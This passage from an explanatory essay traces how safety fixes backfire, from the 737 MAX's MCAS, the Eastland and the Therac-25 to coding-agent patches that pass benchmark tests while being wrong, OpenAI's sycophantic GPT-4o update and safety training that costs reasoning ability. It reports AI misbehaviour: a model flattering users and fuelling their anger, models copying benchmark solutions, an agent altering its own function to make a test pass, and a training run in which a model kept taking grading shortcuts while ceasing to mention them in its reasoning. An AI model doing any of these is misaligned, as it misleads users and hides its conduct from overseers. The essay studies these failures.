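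The first change alone would probably have prevented both crashes, since the two sensors differed by about 20 degrees in one and 59 degrees in the other. Suppose each sensor has a one in 100,000 chance of giving a false high reading on any flight. The original MCAS would activate wrongly about once in 100,000 flights. The revised MCAS would do so only if both sensors were wrong, which would happen about once in 10 billion flights if they fail independently. A shared cause, such as the same repair error on both sensors, would make false activation more likely than this. MCAS would also be unavailable about twice as often, because a fault in either sensor disables it, but the change is still worthwhile because pilots hardly ever need MCAS.

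### Lifeboats, a reactor and a radiation machine

After the *Titanic* sank in 1912 with too few lifeboats, reformers demanded lifeboat places for everyone on board. In *Eastland: Legacy of the Titanic* (1995), the historian George Hilton argues that this campaign led to the loss of the Chicago excursion steamer *Eastland*. On 2 July 1915, her owners added three lifeboats and six rafts, weighing roughly 15 tons, high on the ship. On 24 July, with about 2,500 people aboard, she rolled over beside her dock and 844 died.

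A ship rights itself only if its centre of gravity is low enough. Adding 15 tonnes ten metres above the centre of gravity of a 2,000-tonne ship raises that centre by 15 × 10/2,015 metres, or about 7 centimetres. This would use up most of a ten-centimetre safety margin but little of a one-metre margin. The *Eastland* had been unstable for years and had nearly capsized in 1904, so the lifeboats were at most the last of several causes.

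Fermi 1 was an experimental nuclear reactor near Detroit, cooled by liquid sodium. The sociologist Charles Perrow recounts in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that its designers added zirconium plates to the bottom of the vessel at a late stage, under pressure from a safety committee. If fuel melted, the plates were supposed to help keep it from collecting into a mass that could restart the chain reaction. In October 1966 a plate came loose and blocked the flow of sodium to part of the core, and two fuel assemblies partly melted. Nobody was hurt, but the reactor did not run again until 1970.

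The Therac-25, a computer-controlled machine for treating cancer, gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner reconstructed the history in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993). After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, the manufacturer could not reproduce the failure. Its engineers suspected a switch that detected the position of a turntable, which put the right equipment in the beam's path. They improved the switch mechanism and announced that the machine was at least 100,000 times safer, although they admitted they weren't certain of the cause.

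Overdoses from the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine continued in 1986, when two patients in Tyler, Texas, received them because the software could miss part of a correction if the operator typed it within about eight seconds. The manufacturer told hospitals to disable the key that operators used for such corrections. In January 1987 a different software fault caused an overdose in Yakima, Washington. The program skipped a check of the turntable on every 256th pass, when a counter rolled over to zero. The manufacturer eventually added hardware that could stop an overdose whatever the software did. Leveson and Turner argued that correcting one software fault after another would never have made the machine safe.

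MCAS, the lifeboats and the zirconium plates each added something that could itself do harm. The Therac-25 switch did not, as far as anyone knows. Its danger was false confidence, since the 100,000-fold improvement could apply at most to failures of the switch. In all four cases, the analysis concentrated on the failure the fix was meant to cure. More lifeboats would help people leave a sinking ship, but the owners also needed to know whether the ship would stay upright with the boats on it. Boeing came closest to asking the right question, but it left out the sensor fault that would make MCAS activate.

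### Perrow's argument against adding safety devices

Perrow thought such accidents were unavoidable in systems that are both *complex* and *tightly coupled*. He called a system complex if its parts can affect each other in ways that nobody foresees, and tightly coupled if trouble spreads too fast for people to step in. Small failures in such a system will eventually combine into a disaster. Adding a safety device can make a disaster more likely because the device can interact with the other parts. A system of ten parts has 45 possible pairs, and an eleventh part adds ten more. People may also use the device to take greater risks, as when ships with radar sail faster through fog.

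However, most pairs of parts never affect each other dangerously, so the number of possible interactions doesn't measure the number of accidents. Most of the classes of faults in Belady and Lehman's model would likewise be empty. Whether an extra device makes a system safer depends on how often it prevents an accident and how often it causes one, and Perrow's argument includes neither figure.

Commercial aviation is the best evidence against a general rule that fixes make complex systems more dangerous. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra (2024), in *Airline safety: Still getting better?*, calculated the risk of death for airline passengers worldwide:

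| Period | Passenger boardings per death |
|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 350,000 |
| 1978–1987 | 750,000 |
| 1988–1997 | 1.3 million |
| 1998–2007 | 2.7 million |
| 2008–2017 | 7.9 million |
| 2018–2022 | 13.7 million |

The risk fell by a factor of about 39 while aircraft became far more complex, and the last period includes both 737 MAX crashes. Better engines and entirely new designs account for some of the improvement, so the figures don't isolate the effect of fixes.

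Several practices help airlines and manufacturers learn from failures. Flight recorders preserve the evidence. Investigators work separately from the courts, and Indonesia's investigation committee, KNKT, states in its *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) that it does not intend to assign blame. This makes it easier for people to admit mistakes. The FAA can then order every US operator to make a repair. NASA has collected confidential reports of near misses since 1976, so the industry can also learn from failures that hurt nobody.

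These institutions also correct faulty safety devices. Early systems that warned pilots they were about to hit the ground gave many false alarms, so some crews came to distrust them. Manufacturers reduced the false alarms and later added a map of the terrain, and crashes of this kind became much rarer. Perrow himself recognised that the aviation industry was unusually good at learning from accidents. It has millions of flights a year to learn from, whereas the operators of an experimental reactor may get only one warning.

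These cases don't show what share of safety measures cause disasters. Writers choose cases like the *Eastland* because they ended badly, and have little reason to write about lifeboats that caused no problems. To find the share, researchers would have to track every safety measure introduced in some period. If regulators ordered 300 fixes a year and one in 1,000 caused a fatal crash, there would be a new disaster to study about every three years, even though 99.9% of the fixes had caused none.

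## Patches written by language-model coding agents

A *coding agent* is a language model that edits a code base and runs tools with little human direction. It can write a software fix in minutes, and nobody can examine every such fix as closely as the 737 MAX was examined before it returned to service. Researchers usually judge these fixes automatically, by running tests.

### How SWE-bench scores a fix

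The best-known benchmark, SWE-bench (2023), has 2,294 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. In each task, the agent gets a report of a problem that the developers have since solved, along with the code from before they solved it, and changes the code to fix the problem. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the two sets of hidden tests that decide the score. Tests in the first set fail on the old code and should pass after a correct fix. The second set contains regression tests, which pass on the old code and should still pass after the fix. A fix counts as correct only if it passes every test in both sets.

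In Gu and colleagues' terms, the first set of tests samples a fix's coverage and the second samples its disruption. Both samples can be small. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the developers changed along with their own fix, so an agent can break behavior tested in another file without lowering its score.

In August 2024 OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that software engineers had checked for fairness. By February 2026 the best score was 80.9%, and OpenAI stopped reporting results on the benchmark. Its reviewers had examined 138 tasks that one of its models often failed and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, mostly tests that a correct fix could fail. For example, one test required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that didn't appear in the task description. These flawed tasks make up about 16% of the benchmark, so a model could hardly score much above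 84% legitimately. Every leading model OpenAI tested could also reproduce parts of some tasks or their solutions from memory.

OpenAI recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, on which the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken, some because their tests check so little that an incomplete fix can pass. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the research firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, wants anyone who publishes coding leaderboards to also publish audits of the tests.

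By late 2026, SWE-bench Verified could no longer distinguish between the best agents. Hu (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, found that the scores of adjacent agents in its top ten differed by less than the errors in its tests. But the patches agents wrote for it are still good evidence of how a fix can pass its tests and be wrong.

### Patches that passed and were wrong

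In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) examined 877 patches that three agents had written and that had passed on SWE-bench Verified. They first ran all of each project's tests, not just the test files the benchmark selects, and 68 of the patches (7.8%) failed. One of these changed how the web framework Django encodes session data in a way that did not match the function that decodes it.

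They then had a language model write tests that pass with the developers' fix and fail with the agent's, or the reverse. These tests exposed a difference in behaviour for 29.6% of the patches. A difference isn't necessarily an error, so the researchers checked 77 of these patches by hand and found that 22 were wrong and four were right. They could not judge the other 51 because the original report didn't specify what the program should do in the disputed cases.

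Extrapolating from the 22 wrong patches gives an error rate of about 11% for all passing patches, or about 31% if the 51 undecided patches were also wrong. Half of the 22 caused regressions, and six were incomplete fixes. Li and Paxson, by contrast, found that incomplete fixes were more common than regressions in security patches. One likely reason for the difference is that SWE-bench tests directly for the reported failure, which excludes many incomplete fixes from the count.

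One of the regressions was in SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics. SymPy refuses to create a point with imaginary coordinates:

```
if any(a.is_number and im(a) for a in coords):
    raise ValueError(...)
```

Here `im(a)` gives the imaginary part of a coordinate. Users can tell SymPy not to evaluate expressions, and in that mode `im(a)` always counted as true, even for an ordinary number. SymPy therefore rejected the perfectly valid point (1, 2). The agent's patch skipped the check in that mode:

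```
if evaluate:
    ...  # the same check as before
```

With the agent's patch, the point (1, 2) worked and the tests passed, but SymPy also accepted points with imaginary coordinates, which it had correctly refused before. Wang and colleagues exposed this mistake with a test that tries to create a point from the imaginary unit and 1. The developers had kept the check in their own fix but changed its condition to `im(a).is_zero is False`, so that it rejects a coordinate only if its imaginary part is known not to be zero.

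The same shortcut could create a security vulnerability. Skipping an input check does little harm in a mathematics library, but it might let an attacker into a program that receives input from strangers. Tests of ordinary behaviour would rarely reveal the vulnerability, so passing them is weak evidence that an agent's fix is secure.

### What maintainers would accept

In *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), a study by the research group METR, four maintainers of three SWE-bench projects reviewed 296 patches by five language models, including 265 that had passed the tests. They also reviewed 47 patches that developers had written and the projects had long since adopted. The maintainers did not know which patches came from models and which from developers.

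The maintainers accepted only 68% of the developers' patches, so their standards were stricter or less consistent than those of the original reviewers. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%. On this scale, the models scored about 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the automatic tests, and roughly half of the passing patches were not good enough to adopt.

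That half includes patches that maintainers rejected only for poor style, as well as patches that failed to solve the problem or broke other code, so it is not a rate of faulty fixes. The agents had one attempt, whereas a human developer can usually revise a patch after a review. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, and later models may do better.

### Agents that build on their own changes

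Every SWE-bench task starts from code that people wrote, but an agent that maintains a program has to build on its own earlier work. *SWE-CI* (2026) tests this with 100 tasks, which cover an average of 233 days and 71 commits each from a real project's history. *SlopCodeBench* (2026) reports that in another benchmark, which chained agents' work across 98 milestones, pass rates fell from 80% to 38%. The drop could be due to harder later tasks, agent-written code that was difficult to work with, or earlier mistakes that caused new ones.

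In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) separated these causes. They turned the histories of 140 Python projects into 280 chains of 20 requests, where each request asks for a change in behaviour. The agent handles each request in a new conversation, starting from the code it left after the previous one. Hidden tests check the code after each request, but the agent never learns the results. A chain counts as completed if the final code passes all the tests, even if something broke along the way.

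| Model | Requests completed | Chains completed | Chains with no failure at any point | Chains with a regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 84.0% | 66.7% | 55.8% | 22.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 80.8% | 61.6% | 50.5% | 28.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 75.2% | 53.2% | 38.7% | 35.1% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 73.2% | 51.5% | 38.2% | 40.5% |
| GLM-5.3 | 73.0% | 51.2% | 39.8% | 30.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 68.8% | 44.2% | 33.7% | 42.8% |
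| Claude Opus 4.8 | 66.2% | 39.2% | 27.5% | 42.4% |

(Three more models, not shown, completed between 45% and 51% of chains.)

A chain gives an agent 20 chances to break something, so the regression rate per chain is higher than the rate per request. If a regression was equally likely at every request, Opus 5.5 caused about one per 77 requests and Kimi K3 about one per 36. Accumulation also explains much of the gap between the success rates for single requests and whole chains. On code known to be correct, the agents completed about 95% of requests. At that rate, an agent would complete 20 in a row 36% of the time (0.95²⁰), and the average in the experiment was 39%.

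The agents completed only 66 to 84% of the individual requests in the chains, mainly because they were building on their own undetected mistakes. After one such mistake, they failed the next request far more often. Some of those requests were harder, but the agents failed the same ones 9 to 19 percentage points less often when working on the developers' code. Nearly every model's most common mistake was to break behaviour unrelated to the request.

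Agents' code was a good foundation for later changes when it was correct. Cuadron and Gupta compared requests built on agents' code that had passed every test with the same requests built on developers' code. The results differed by at most 3.6 points for any model and by about one point on average. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (2026) found that tests starting from developers' code overstate what agents can sustain on their own. Undetected mistakes may account for much of that overstatement.

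The experiment can't show whether people would do better on the same chains, because the developers' own code defined the correct answers. It also covers only Python, and many of the projects are small.

### Repairing regressions

Agents can also repair regressions, and they repair more when shown the change that caused each one. In *From Empirical Evaluation to Context-Aware Enhancement*, Ho, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025) collected 200 regressions from Java and Python projects. The best method given the causal change used GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and repaired 39. The best method without that information repaired about 24. Older repair tools, which do not use language models, repaired none of the Java regressions. Current models would probably do much better, but the benefit of seeing the original change is a good reason to trace it. Claude Code did this cheaply in Kondo and colleagues' test.

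Reverting a faulty change is not always enough. A commit to jsoup, a library that reads web pages and XML files, converted the names of closing tags to lower case even when the user had asked to keep capitals, so `</FOO>` no longer matched its opening tag. The old code had never converted the names, so restoring it could have caused a mismatch for users who wanted lower case. The developers' fix applied the user's setting to both tags.

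Cuadron and Gupta tested newer models on their own mistakes. Without feedback, the agents fixed 8 to 30% of newly failing tests at the next request. When they were told once that verification had failed and given one chance to repair the work, they fixed 28 to 60%. Sending this message after every failed request raised the average share of completed chains of requests from 51% to 59%. It also raised the share of chains with a regression by 3 to 9 percentage points, so the agents sometimes broke one thing while repairing another.

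Later rounds of repair fixed fewer mistakes. Two of the models, GPT-5.6 and Kimi K3, repaired about 30% of their mistakes in one round and 54 to 59% after eight. No round after the fourth added more than three percentage points, even though over 40% of the mistakes remained. Fewer than one attempt in ten succeeded from the fifth round on. The chance of failing again rose much more steeply than it did for Mozilla's bugs. Telling the agent once which tests failed helped as much as about three rounds of telling it only that its work was wrong, because the test names gave it new information about its mistake.

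### Faults that spread between simultaneous changes

When several agents change one project at the same time, one may adapt its work to another's mistake. *A Threshold Model of Fault Propagation in AI-Native Software Ecosystems* (Russo, 2026) gives a hypothetical example. One agent rewrites a function that decides which days belong to a billing period, and wrongly leaves out the last day. In the same file, a second agent is adding a function that counts the days in a period. When it brings in the first agent's change, one of its tests fails, and it makes the test pass by changing its own function to leave out the last day too. Reverting the first change then repairs only one of the two functions.

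Russo treats this spread as a branching process, with the ratio

R = qκ.

R here is the average number of other changes to which one faulty change passes its fault, and is distinct from the re-fix ratio. Two changes are *in contention* if they are open at the same time and modify the same file. The crossing probability, q, is the chance that a fault passes from one such change to the other. The mean excess degree, κ (kappa), is the average number of further changes in contention with a change that a fault has just reached. As with the re-fix ratio, the process dies out if R is below 1.

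Suppose ten changes are open. One is a large refactoring that shares a file with each of the other nine, and those nine share no files with each other.

1. A fault that crosses one of the nine links arrives at the refactoring half the time, where it meets eight further changes. The other half of the time it arrives at a small change and meets none.
2. The average is κ = (8 + 0)/2 = 4.
3. If q is 10%, R is 0.4 and the spread dies out. R reaches 1 when q is 25%.

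The general formula is κ = (⟨k²⟩ − ⟨k⟩)/⟨k⟩, where k is the number of changes that contend with a given change and the brackets denote averages. In the example, ⟨k⟩ is 1.8 and ⟨k²⟩ is 9, so κ is again 4. The formula applies to a large network in which changes have these numbers of links but connect at random. In the example's network of only ten changes, a fault could reach no new changes after two steps.

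Russo measured contention among 33,105 changes made by agents in 2,731 public projects. Most projects had too little contention for the fault to spread this way. But 13 projects, which held 42.5% of the changes, had a κ above 20, so a q of 5% would push R above 1. Pooling all the changes gives a κ of 107.6 and a threshold for q of 0.93%, but no single project has that threshold. Counting only shared code files lowers the pooled κ to 25.7 and raises the threshold to about 4%.

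Nobody has measured q. Russo tried to, by planting faults in 20 recorded pairs of changes and replaying them, but none of the trials was usable because the agents had written the changes before the faults were planted and so couldn't react to them. Russo's first proposal for later research is to show that an agent does take over another's fault in this way. The study shows where faults would have many opportunities to spread, but it doesn't show that they spread.

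The measured κ may also be too high. It counts every pair of changes that overlapped at some point over seven months, but a fault can pass only from an earlier change to a later one. In the project with the most contention, 96% of the contention was in documentation and automated-build files, where faults may rarely pass from one change to another.

Busy projects could also fail more often simply because reviewers run out of time and let faults through. Splitting a file that many changes share would help if Russo's model is right, while adding reviewers would help if the current ones are overloaded. Both explanations could be true, since a hurried reviewer is also less likely to stop a fault from spreading.

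### Cheap searches and scarce reviewers

Agents also find faults with little effort, as the large number of fixes to old Linux code in 2026 suggests. *PROBE* (Paina, Müller and colleagues, 2026) had ten models search the code of 20 projects as it stood on 1 January 2025. Maintainers fixed 2,457 of the bugs in that code over the next 18 months, and the study checked how many of these the models found.

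The best run, by GPT-5.6 Sol, found 20.8% and cost $1,185. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 15.2% for $73. In every run, at least 90% of the reported bugs were not among those the maintainers had fixed. Even so, judges, mainly other language models, considered 85% of a sample of reports valid. Agents tended to report wrong arithmetic and comparisons, while maintainers more often fixed missing support for some kinds of input.

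DeepSeek's $73 search produced 5,019 reports. If 85% were valid and few were duplicates, the search found about 4,300 real bugs, which would take maintainers more than two and a half years to fix at the rate they work. Paina and colleagues estimate that over two-thirds of the valid bugs found by agents would remain unfixed for at least a decade. Finding bugs is therefore no longer the main constraint in these projects.

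Agents could also write the fixes. If 11% of the fixes that passed their tests were wrong, as Wang and colleagues estimate, 4,300 fixes would include about 470 faulty ones. At a re-fix ratio of 0.11, repairs converge easily, at 1.12 fixes per fault, but only if someone notices the faulty fixes. In Cuadron and Gupta's unsupervised chains, agents eventually repaired only 14 to 33% of the tests that failed. A project run this way could have a very low recorded re-fix ratio and still accumulate many faults.

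Some of the 4,300 bugs may not be worth fixing, like the rarest faults in Adams's IBM data. Prioritizing bugs that often affect users, or that an attacker could exploit, would save more reviewing time than fixing bugs in the order agents report them.

Having another model review the changes would not yet solve the problem. When Cuadron and Gupta asked ten models whether finished changes were correct, the models were right 53% of the time. Lenient models accepted 77 to 95% of the wrong changes, and strict ones rejected 41 to 58% of the correct ones. Tests that agents wrote for their own work also barely reduced their mistakes, probably because an agent can carry the misunderstanding behind its code into its tests. Tests that compare a program before and after a change, like Meta's, avoid some of this problem.

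Once an agent had repaired a mistake, later requests failed no more often than if it had never made one. Reviewers may therefore prevent several later failures by trying out a new feature for a few minutes before giving the agent its next task.

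## GPT-4o's sycophantic update and other changes to training rewards

Developers who retrain a language model can't confine a change to a few lines the way a coding agent can. A training step aimed at one behaviour can improve another, worsen it or have no effect on it.

### How one training step affects other behaviours

Training scores each behaviour with a *loss*, a number that falls as the model does better. The *gradient* of a loss lists how fast it rises as each weight increases. To lower loss A, training moves the weights a small distance against A's gradient:

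θ′ = θ − η∇A,

where θ stands for all the weights and η is the step size. For a small step, any other loss B changes by roughly its own gradient times that movement:

B(θ′) − B(θ) ≈ −η(∇A · ∇B).

The dot is the inner product, calculated by multiplying the two gradients weight by weight and adding up the results. If the total is positive, the fix for A also improves B, but if it is negative, the fix makes B worse, which is called *gradient interference*.

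Take a toy model with two weights, u and v, both equal to 1, that decide how much praise goes into a reply. For a weak business plan the praise is u + v = 2, but the right amount is 1. For a strong plan it is 2u + v = 3. Each loss is half the square of the error, so the gradient for the weak plan is (1, 1). A step of η = 0.1 lowers both weights to 0.9. Praise for the weak plan falls to 1.8, as intended, and praise for the strong plan falls to 2.7. Whether that second change does harm depends on how much praise the strong plan deserved:

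| Loss | Gradient | Inner product with (1, 1) | Predicted change | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak plan | (1, 1) | 2 | −0.20 | −0.18 |
| Strong plan, if it deserved 3.5 | (−1, −0.5) | −1.5 | +0.15 | +0.195 |
| Strong plan, if it deserved 2.5 | (1, 0.5) | 1.5 | −0.15 | −0.105 |

(The predictions are slightly off because the gradients change during the step. Smaller steps give smaller errors.)

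Developers can calculate the inner product for any behaviour they have examples of, but they get no warning about behaviours nobody thought to measure.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025, when about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The update was meant to make the model's default personality feel more intuitive and effective, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published four days later. Instead the model became *sycophantic*, or too eager to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

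A second account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains what had changed in training. OpenAI combined several adjustments that had each looked beneficial individually and were intended to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This signal is often useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong with an answer, but users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

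OpenAI has not published the weights it gave these signals, but a hypothetical example shows how individually harmless changes can combine to cause harm. Suppose the primary signal scores a candid answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while user feedback scores them 0.5 and 0.9.

| Weight of user feedback | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 20% | 0.74 | 0.66 |
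| 40% | 0.68 | 0.72 |

Training therefore rewards candour over flattery until user feedback carries more than a third of the weight. If two changes each shift 20% of the weight to signals like user feedback, either would pass a test on its own, but together they shift 40%, which is enough to reward flattery.

Before release, the combined model generally looked good on OpenAI's standard tests, which cover subjects such as mathematics, coding and personality. Users also seemed to like it in an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small share of users and compares the results. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance, but its release process did not include a test for sycophancy.

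The only warning came from staff who tried the model by hand. Some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but none explicitly named sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the good test results and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

The A/B test was a poor check on this change because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that training had just rewarded. A more flattering model would therefore tend to do well on it. CrowdStrike's validator had a similar weakness, since it compared new rules with a definitions file that was wrong.

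By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. A developer can keep a copy of a model's old weights, so reverting a model update is simpler than reverting a change to the Linux kernel, where later changes may depend on the faulty one. But reverting also removes whatever the update had improved.

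OpenAI announced these changes to its checks:

- Problems with honesty, reliability or personality can block a release, even if the only evidence is staff members' judgement and the A/B tests look good.
- Tests for sycophancy become part of the release process.
- Some updates go first to volunteers who agree to try them and report problems.
- Hands-on testing counts for more in the final decision.
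- OpenAI improves its standard tests and A/B tests, and checks more closely whether a model follows its published principles.
- It announces even subtle updates, with their known limitations.

The first change matters most, because testers had doubts about the update in April and OpenAI gave those doubts too little weight. Adding a test for sycophancy guards against a repeat of this failure, but it won't catch other behaviours that nobody has thought to test.

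There is little public evidence of how well the new checks work, though OpenAI did start publishing sycophancy results. In the system card for GPT-5, released in August 2025, the score on its sycophancy test fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model. That compares two different models, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the checks. After many users complained that GPT-5 was cold, OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying customers and made GPT-5 warmer. It said its internal tests showed no increase in sycophancy.

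### A penalty that reached the model's reasoning

In October 2026 Google described a training run in which a fix improved the measured results without improving the model's behaviour. The developers had penalised the model for taking shortcuts, such as exploiting a weakness in the grading instead of doing the task. The penalty also accidentally applied to the reasoning the model writes before answering.

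The run was small and did not contribute to any model that Google released. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026):

| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Words about shortcuts in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Features of the solutions that suggest a shortcut | Up 26% |
| Share of shortcuts that the reasoning did not mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

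The fix would have looked like a success to anyone who judged it by the first line. But if there were 100 shortcuts at the start and their number grew by 26%, as the features in the solutions did, unmentioned shortcuts would have risen from about 11 to 46. Those the model discussed openly would have fallen only from 89 to 80, a much smaller drop than the one in the vocabulary describing them.

The penalty made this outcome likely because a model could avoid the penalty either by not taking a shortcut or by not writing about it. Suppose passing a task earns 1 point, mentioning a shortcut loses half a point, and a shortcut always passes while an honest attempt passes 40% of the time. An honest attempt then earns 0.4 points on average, a shortcut the model mentions earns 0.5, and an unmentioned shortcut earns 1. A bigger penalty would lower the score for the mentioned shortcut but not for the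 unmentioned one. Training can produce this result without the model intending to conceal anything, because it makes the highest-scoring kind of answer more common.

Google compared this run with a similar one in which the reasoning was hidden from the penalty. Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in the second run, which is good evidence that the penalty suppressed them in the first. It is less clear that the penalty caused the 26% rise, since models can learn more shortcuts in ordinary training.

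By the definitions used for software, the fix was incomplete, because the shortcuts continued. It also caused a regression, because the reasoning had become less useful for finding them. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* criticises Anthropic for the same kind of error that Google made.

### Tasks that an update makes worse

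An update can also raise a model's average score while making it fail many tasks it used to get right. If accuracy rises from 80% to 82%, the model may have gained 2% of the tasks and lost none, or gained 20% and lost 18%. Researchers call a task that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong a *negative flip*.

In *SAVeR²*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a reasoning model with 7 billion weights to handle harmful requests more safely. Its average on five general tests barely changed, from 65.5% to 64.8%. But its score on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, fell from 39.8% to 33.7%, and small gains on three of the other tests offset a little under half of that drop's effect on the average. On LiveCodeBench, the model went from solving 66 of 166 problems to solving 56, so at least ten problems went from right to wrong, and more did if the new version solved any that the old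 one couldn't.

Counting negative flips takes more than one run, because a language model's output is usually partly random. A model that solves a task 90% of the time will get it right on one run and wrong on the next in 9% of cases, without any update. Such tasks are like flaky tests in software. Developers can reduce the problem by running each version several times and comparing success rates.

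They can then compare losses with gains. Suppose an update worsens the results on 60 of 1,000 tasks and improves them on 40. If each of these 100 changes were equally likely to go either way, the two counts would typically differ by about ten. A difference of 20 is therefore reasonable evidence of harm, although the score has dropped by only two points. The losses are also more alarming if they are all in one subject than if they are scattered across many.

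Some training methods try to reduce negative flips directly. In 2021 Sijie Yan and colleagues proposed one for image classifiers that trains the new model to imitate the old one, with extra weight on examples the old one got right. *MUSCLE* (2024), by researchers at Apple and elsewhere, applies a related idea to language models by training a small additional component for compatibility with the earlier version. It reduced negative flips by up to 40% in an update from Meta's Llama 1 to Llama 2. But imitating the old model too closely would preserve its mistakes.

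Developers can easily build a regression test for questions with known answers by keeping the tasks that the old version of a model reliably solved and rerunning them after every update. For tone, honesty or judgement, they have to compare the old and new versions' answers and decide whether each difference was intended.

### Reasoning ability lost to safety training

The best-documented large regressions in a language model come from safety training. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) started with a 32-billion-weight model that other researchers had trained to reason at length before answering. They trained it further on 1,000 harmful questions, using one of two sets of answers. DirectRefusal pairs each question with a short, fixed line of reasoning and a refusal. SafeChain uses long reasoning written by another model.

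| Version | Average reasoning accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| Then trained on DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| Then trained on SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |

Each stage of training damaged what the previous one had achieved. Reasoning training more than tripled the rate of harmful answers. DirectRefusal training, which took ten minutes, almost eliminated them but left the model worse at reasoning than before the reasoning training. On AIME24, a mathematics competition with 30 problems, the number solved fell from 12 to 4, so at least eight problems were negative flips.

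SafeChain did much less damage but also fixed much less. Huang and colleagues concluded that the trade-off seemed unavoidable when safety training follows reasoning training. Their own results contained a hint that the choice of data might soften it. SafeChain cost another model, DeepSeek32B, only one percentage point on a test of graduate-level science, and they suspected that this was because a related DeepSeek model had written the SafeChain reasoning. (It also reduced that model's harmful answers only from 50.7% to 42.1%.)

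Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation on a smaller model in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*. They asked the model to rewrite the safety examples in its own words before they trained it on them. If a rewritten example rambled or commented on the instructions, they used the original.

| Safety data | Reasoning accuracy, original wording | Reasoning accuracy, rewritten |
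|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5% | 48.7% |
| STAR-1 | 40.7% | 44.1% |
| R1-ACT | 21.1% | 42.3% |

The model had scored 57.8% before any safety training, so rewriting DirectRefusal recovered about three quarters of the loss. The average safety score fell only from 99.5% to 96.3%, though resistance to one set of *jailbreaks* (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) fell from 98.8% to 91.2%. Xie and colleagues also found that reasoning declined more when the training data differed more from the model's usual output. This makes sense because unfamiliar wording produces large errors, so training changes the weights more to reproduce a style unrelated to safety.

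They also report that ten examples were enough to produce effective refusals, which suggests that much of the usual safety training adds risk with little benefit. The size of the losses is less certain because some of the low scores may reflect answers that were cut off by a length limit. Every answer, including the reasoning, had to fit within 5,000 *tokens*, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. On one broad test, the reasoning model scored 28.7% even before safety training, compared with 57.4% for a non-reasoning model of the same size.

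### Mixing in old data and correcting the gradient

This problem predates reasoning models. In 2022 OpenAI described InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT trained on people's preferences between answers. It followed instructions better than the original model but did worse on some standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. OpenAI then mixed some of the original training text into the new training, which reduced the losses but did not remove all of them.

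The formula for a training step explains why this helps. If the training adds B's gradient with a weight β, then B changes by

−η(∇A · ∇B + β|∇B|²),

where |∇B|² is the inner product of B's gradient with itself. That term is never negative, so a large enough β cancels the interference. In the toy model where the strong plan deserved 3.5, the inner product is −1.5 and |∇B|² is 1.25, so β has to be at least 1.5/1.25, or 1.2. The combined gradient is then (−0.2, 0.4), and praise for the strong plan stays at exactly 3. The cost is slower progress. The loss for the weak plan falls by about 0.02 per step instead of 0.2.

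A fixed β will be too small at some steps and unnecessarily large at others. Sun and colleagues therefore calculate, at each step, the smallest correction that removes the conflict, and apply no correction when the two gradients already agree. They also mix in reasoning problems, choosing those that conflict least with the safety training.

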